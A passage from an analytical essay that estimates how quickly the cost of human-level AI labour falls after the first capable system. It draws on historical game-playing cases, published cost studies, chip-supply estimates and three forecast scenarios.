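Inference costs for Go fell 5- to 10-fold a year, in line with what Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmark prices. Costs fell much more slowly for chess and much faster for the puzzles.

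Special chips matter less here than in the hardware histories. Nobody in the finished cases made the task cheap by designing a chip for it after the first success. Chess programs moved off special chips, Go programs used chips that already existed, and the puzzles became cheap through better models. Each task was also too small a market to repay the cost of designing a chip, which won't be true of a system that can do paid work.

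### Which cases get into the table

The table includes the finished cases because they were famous and then became cheap. Tasks that stay expensive tend to drop out of such lists, so the average time to become cheap looks too short. Suppose three tasks became cheap after 1, 2 and 10 years, and two others are still expensive after more than 10 years. The median of the finished cases is 2 years, but the median of all five is 10.

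Such tasks exist, though few people write about them. In 2007, a Canadian group finished proving that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, after running dozens of computers on and off since 1989. Hardly anyone has a reason to repeat the proof, so there is no later cost to compare with the first. ARC Prize thinks many, perhaps most, of the problems that reasoning systems could in principle automate are still too expensive to be worth automating.

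Wasteful first runs push the cost ratios up. A team that wants to be first has little reason to economise, so some of the later saving comes from cutting computing it never needed. In 2015 DeepMind had a version of AlphaGo that ran on one machine with 8 GPUs. A version with 176 GPUs won 77% of the games between them, which is a clear advantage but a small one for 22 times the hardware. Deep Blue had less computing to spare, because Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. That may be one reason the annual factor for chess is so low.

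The end date can introduce the opposite error. Deep Fritz's public win came in 2006, but the drawn matches of 2003 suggest that a PC may have been good enough a few years earlier. Moving the date to 2003 would shorten the interval from nearly ten years to about six.

Cost limits on leaderboards add a further distortion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost under $10,000 to run. A limit of the same size removed o3-preview's costlier run from the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard after its estimated cost rose tenfold. Someone who reconstructs the history from such a list will miss the most expensive successes and begin measuring the fall in cost too late. The best starting figure would be the cost of the cheapest run that could have reached the same level on the day of the first success, but laboratories rarely publish it.

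## Forecasting the gap for human-level systems

The gap runs from the first system that can do a whole human job at any price to cheap work with enough capacity for wide use. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a low cost is:

*T* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln(*r*)

Here *C*₀ is what an hour of human-level work costs at the start, *C*₁ is the target cost and *r* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. An hour of work means the amount a competent person would finish in an hour, however long the machine takes over it. Starting from $1,000 an hour:

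| Annual factor *r* | Years to $100 an hour | Years to $10 | Years to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

These three rates span most of the price records for fixed benchmark scores. An error in *r* usually changes the gap more than an error in the starting cost. If a forecast assumes a starting cost of $1,000 and a factor of 5, the gap will be five months longer than predicted if the true starting cost is $2,000, and two years longer if the true factor is 3.

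### What a better chip would add

Suppose the cost falls threefold a year, and after 2.5 years a specialized chip cuts it another 30-fold. By then ordinary progress has brought the cost from $1,000 to about $64. The chip takes it to $2.14, and eight more months of ordinary progress take it to $1. The gap is about 3.2 years instead of 6.3. In general, a one-time gain of *g* shortens the gap by ln(*g*)/ln(*r*) years, as long as the chip arrives before the cost reaches the target.

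This calculation works only if the annual factor excludes hardware gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in prices, which already includes the effects of better chips and thinner margins. Combining a 30-fold chip gain with a fivefold annual trend would shorten the gap to 2.5 years but count some of the same hardware gains twice. It is safer to start from their estimate of about threefold a year for algorithms alone and account for hardware separately, although even that estimate probably includes some gains from chip design.

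A 30-fold gain is also far too large for a system that starts on today's chips, since the best general-purpose AI ASICs lead GPUs by a factor of about two or less. If algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and ordinary hardware progress contributes 1.4, the combined factor is 4.2 a year and the gap is 4.8 years. A further twofold gain from a better ASIC shortens the gap to 4.3 years.

A chip with the model wired into it might save more. The roughly sixfold saving from the only such chip on the market would shorten the gap by 1.25 years at the same rate. But the saving would probably be smaller for a system doing a whole job, because it is likely to need a large model and long sessions.

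### The starting cost is partly a choice

Nobody can know *C*₀ in advance, because it depends on how much the first buyer is willing to spend. Suppose a system that costs $1,000 an hour would arrive in January 2030, and costs fall fivefold a year. A government willing to pay $10,000 an hour could have the same capability about 1.4 years earlier, in the summer of 2028. The gap would then be 5.7 years instead of 4.3, because the work would still reach $1 an hour in the spring of 2034.

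A gap can therefore be long because the first system came early, rather than because the cheap one came late. Forecasting the date of the cheap system directly is a better way to estimate when AI labour will be widespread. The gap is more useful for estimating how long governments, researchers and employers will have between seeing that a machine can do a job and facing such machines in large numbers.

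Spending more can bring a capability sooner only if it improves the model's performance, and on many tasks a model stops improving however long it runs. A very expensive first run tends to contain waste that engineers can remove quickly, so the cost may fall faster at first from $10,000 than it would have from $1,000. An early demonstration may also speed up the work that makes the system cheap, by attracting funding or producing examples for training smaller models.

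### Ord and Denain on the cost of inference

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the first human-level systems may cost more to run than the people they could replace. Before reasoning models, developers improved AI mainly by training larger models on more data, and they could spread the training cost over all users. If progress instead comes from running a model for longer on each task, the cost recurs with every task.

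Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, so matching ten times as much training would take about 27 times as much inference. Ord saw an advantage in this, because safety researchers could study such systems, and world leaders could see them demonstrated, before they were cheap enough to transform society.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) looked for signs that this was happening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do it. Ord used a METR chart of task length against spending to calculate an hourly rate, dividing the cost of a task by its length. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

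| Model | Cheapest hourly rate | Hourly rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13, where its performance levels off |
| GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

By these figures, GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour task, about 25 times as much for less than three times the length. The cost per completed task is higher, because models fail about half the time on tasks this long. At a 50% success rate, each hour of completed work from o3 would cost about $700.

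Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with task length, and listed several weaknesses. The sample was small, and METR had apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, an expensive older model, so their true costs could be several times lower. The hourly costs may also be overstated because the chart relates a model's performance to the budget it needs, and many successful runs may finish well under that budget. If the budget is $10 but the model typically solves the task for $2, dividing $10 by the task's length overstates the hourly cost fivefold.

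In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to a related essay by Ord on reinforcement learning. Ord had compared two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. In one, 100 times as much inference raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for training was about half as steep, matching the gain from inference would take 100², or 10,000, times as much training. If training gives such poor returns, most further progress has to come from longer and more expensive answers.

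Denain accepted that harder tasks often take more steps, and that users pay for those steps each time. But he doubted the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and a better training method can change the slope. One study at a much smaller scale found that the slope differed more than twofold between two training methods.

His main objection was that the burden is temporary. Developers can train a small model on a large one's reasoning, teach models to reason in fewer words and serve each token more efficiently. In Denain's example, the first AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At fivefold a year, the slower end of his range, the cost takes 2.9 years to reach $500.

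The two positions are mostly compatible, because Ord's argument concerns *C*₀ and Denain's concerns *r*. Ord also expected a wait while costs fell. Denain's point matters more for a fixed job, since an employer who needs a competent bookkeeper has no reason to buy newer models once an older one does the work. Ord's concern would last longer in work where rivals compete on quality, such as research or trading, because buyers may keep paying for the longest reasoning available.

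Ord's essay for Forethought also describes how a system that is expensive to run can help train a cheaper one. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having a network play Go with the help of a long search, then training the network to predict what the search had found. The new network played better without search than the old one did. A developer whose human-level system takes hours to do a task could try the same method, using the system's finished work to train a model that does the task in minutes. However, most jobs lack the exact score that Go provides for checking results.

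### What an AI company already spends

AI use by OpenAI's researchers suggests how much a willing buyer might pay. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which is $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. An hour of human-level research would therefore have cost about $300 if the agents contributed as much as one additional researcher, or $900 if they contributed a third as much, which is close to the $1,000 in the first table.

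Each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per day. Dividing the $2,400 by those hours gives roughly $53 per agent-hour, but this is a rough figure because the $2,400 is a median and the hours are an average. An agent-hour is also not equivalent to an hour of human work. OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

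This spending has been rising fast, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which uses the same list-price measure. If the median researcher's spending kept up that pace, it would reach nearly $10,000 a day after two more doublings. OpenAI probably spends less than that, because it pays its own costs rather than list prices. Even so, a company that expects AI to improve its next model is likely to accept a very high *C*₀, and the first system that can do a researcher's whole job may well appear at such a company, at a price few other employers would pay.

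### From a low cost to wide use

A low cost per hour doesn't mean that enough machines exist to do the work. The number of workers that the world's chips can run at once is roughly:

workers at once = *H* / *C*

*H* is the hourly cost of owning and running all the chips available for this work, and *C* is the cost of an hour of human-level work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate from January 2026 that the world's AI chips together have the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 37 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

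Suppose half of them are available for human-level work, and each costs $1 an hour to own and run. *H* is then about $19 million an hour. Because machines can work all 168 hours of the week, each does the work of about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks:

| Cost of an hour's work | Workers at once | Equivalent full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19,000 | 79,000 |
| $100 | 190,000 | 790,000 |
| $10 | 1.9 million | 7.9 million |
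| $1 | 19 million | 79 million |

At $1,000 an hour, the world's supply would amount to the staff of one large company. The system might be well known but affect few people's jobs. Ord made the same point about copies of a model. A developer might be able to run millions of copies of an ordinary model on its training chips, but a model that needed 100 times as much inference could take on only 1% as many tasks.

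Published estimates of AI labour are higher because they cover only work that models can already do. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100, which costs about 50 cents at $1 per chip-hour, replaces an hour of expert labour on such tasks. All 37 million H100-equivalents would then do the work of about 75 million people. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy the equivalent of tens of millions of workers on a narrow set of tasks. The supply of AI labour might look like this near the end of the gap, once a whole job is as cheap for AI to do as today's easy tasks.

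Even then, the supply of machine workers would be limited. caseymilkweed puts the number of human knowledge workers at roughly 1 billion. If each works 40 hours a week, doing all their work would take about 240 million machine workers running around the clock, about 13 times as many as the last row of the table allows.

Electricity and money both limit how fast *H* can grow. The 15 million H100-equivalents of early 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each, so a system that used 1,000 of them to do one person's job would draw 670 kilowatts. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, while the power and money needed for each unit fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, total power use and spending will grow about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years. Power use would then exceed 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so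 it would have to approach $10 trillion, about a third of the current output of the US economy.

Human-level AI would make spending on that scale easier to imagine. If a machine does $100 of work for $10, buyers will bid up chip rental prices, and builders can borrow against the profit. Factories can sometimes respond quickly. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's TPUs by its partner Broadcom rose about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are also faster. But one supplier can increase shipments partly by outbidding others for the same factory space, and new factories take years to build.

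Memory could be as tight a limit as arithmetic. A 128,000-token session with Llama 3 70B needs a 43-gigabyte cache. If every H100-equivalent came with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, as an H100 does, half of the 37 million could hold about 35 million such sessions, with no room left for the models' weights. If each worker consisted of ten agents, that would be enough for 3.5 million workers. Newer models have smaller caches, and operators can move idle sessions to slower memory, so the true limit is probably higher.

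During a shortage, the price of the work depends on what chip owners can charge. If rents are *m* times the owners' cost, buyers wait an extra ln(*m*)/ln(*r*) years for a given price. With *r* at 5, a doubling of rents adds about five months and a tenfold increase adds 1.4 years. Scarcity therefore delays cheap access only modestly, as long as algorithms keep improving. Better algorithms also ease the shortage by letting each chip do more work.

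### AI research done by AI

All these calculations treat *r* as constant. If AI systems do more of the research that makes AI cheaper, *r* could rise during the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when such a feedback loop would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

The model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a chip can produce on those tasks. A gain in efficiency works like hiring more automated researchers. Tadepalli treats the tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Under the paper's central assumption about how strongly the tasks depend on each other, automating 60% of them could raise research output at most about tenfold, even if AI labour were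 free. The tasks people still had to do would limit any further gain.

Greater capability alone can't sustain the loop either. If AI learns to do more tasks but each chip produces no more, the same supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks. New ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. So the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by the tasks left to people.

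Tadepalli estimates whether that holds from recent trends. For efficiency:

return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Both rates are continuous annual rates, which means efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and estimates how much research work consists of long tasks. The result is 3.45, well above 1.

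| Outcome in 200,000 simulations | Share |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency is fast enough | 7% |
| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat 49% as the probability that this will happen. The finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations is more reliable. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. That rate is essentially the part of *r* that comes from algorithms, and the main estimate of it comes from Gundlach and colleagues. The same poorly measured number determines both how long the gap is at a constant rate and whether the rate will stay constant.

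A self-sustaining loop could still be slow. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, with a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated effort, speeds up progress by only about 5%, which would hardly change a four-year gap. At the top of the paper's range, where the lower of the two returns is 2.21, each doubling makes progress 2.3 times as fast, and the gap could shrink to almost nothing. At the bottom of the range, 0.44, each doubling slows progress by about a third. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of them could hold back research even if AI researchers were plentiful.

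Some direct evidence suggests that research has already sped up. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If algorithmic progress that used to cut costs threefold a year became 1.9 times as fast, it would cut them by a factor of 3^1.9, or about 8, each year. Together with a hardware factor of 1.4, that would shorten the gap from $1,000 to $1 from 4.8 years to 2.9. At the low and high ends of METR's interval, the gap would be 3.5 and 2.0 years.

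That calculation assumes that cost reductions speed up as much as benchmark scores do, but nobody has measured whether they do. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On the other hand, most price records, including the trends from 2024 and 2025, come from a time when AI did little of the research, so they may understate how fast prices will fall over the next few years. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

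### Three scenarios

The scenarios below count AI labour as widespread when the world can run 50 million workers at once at a cost of $1 an hour each. Together they would do about as much work as 210 million people in full-time jobs. Reaching that point takes a low enough cost and a large enough *H*, so the gap is the longer of the two waits:

| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cost of an hour's work | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
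| Annual fall in cost (*r*) | 10 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Annual growth in *H* | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Years until the cost is $100 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Years until the cost is $1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Years until *H* reaches $50 million an hour | 1.7 | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| Gap | 2.0 years | 4.3 years | 10.3 years |

All three scenarios start from the supply of chips at the end of 2026. If the first human-level system arrives later, more chips will be available and capacity will be less of a constraint. The annual falls in cost already include hardware improvements, so none of the scenarios adds a separate gain from a new kind of chip.

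The short scenario assumes that the first system emerges from ordinary commercial agents, which already cost roughly $53 an hour at OpenAI, rather than from a special project with a huge budget. It also assumes that costs fall tenfold a year. That rate is at the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, and would probably require either help from automated research or prices for real work that fall as fast as the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Investors would also have to keep increasing their spending at the recent pace. The system would cost no more than a skilled professional from the first day, so there would be almost no period in which it existed but employers couldn't afford it.

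In the middle scenario, a laboratory pays several times a professional's wage to run the first human-level system, as OpenAI may already be doing with its agents. Costs then fall fivefold a year, the low end of the range seen on benchmarks, because a system that does a whole job is harder to shrink than one that passes an exam. Data centre construction slows but continues. This scenario seems the most plausible of the three because none of its assumptions goes beyond what the industry has already done. The system would start to compete with skilled staff on cost after about a year and a half, long before its cost fell to $1.

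The long scenario begins with a state or a company that spends $10,000 an hour to reach human-level performance early. Small models then prove too brittle for whole jobs, so costs fall only threefold a year, and a shortage of power, money or factory space limits the growth of *H* to 10% a year. Capacity rather than cost determines when this gap ends. During the gap's last two years, the work would cost $1 an hour to do, but chip owners could charge much more for it.

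The assumptions can be combined in other ways. A starting cost of $10,000 that falls tenfold a year, with *H* growing 1.8-fold a year, gives a gap of four years, close to the middle scenario. The gap could still be long with a starting cost of $100. If *H* grew only 10% a year, the cost could reach $1 in two years, but it would take another eight years to have enough chips, unless better algorithms pushed the cost well below $1 in the meantime.
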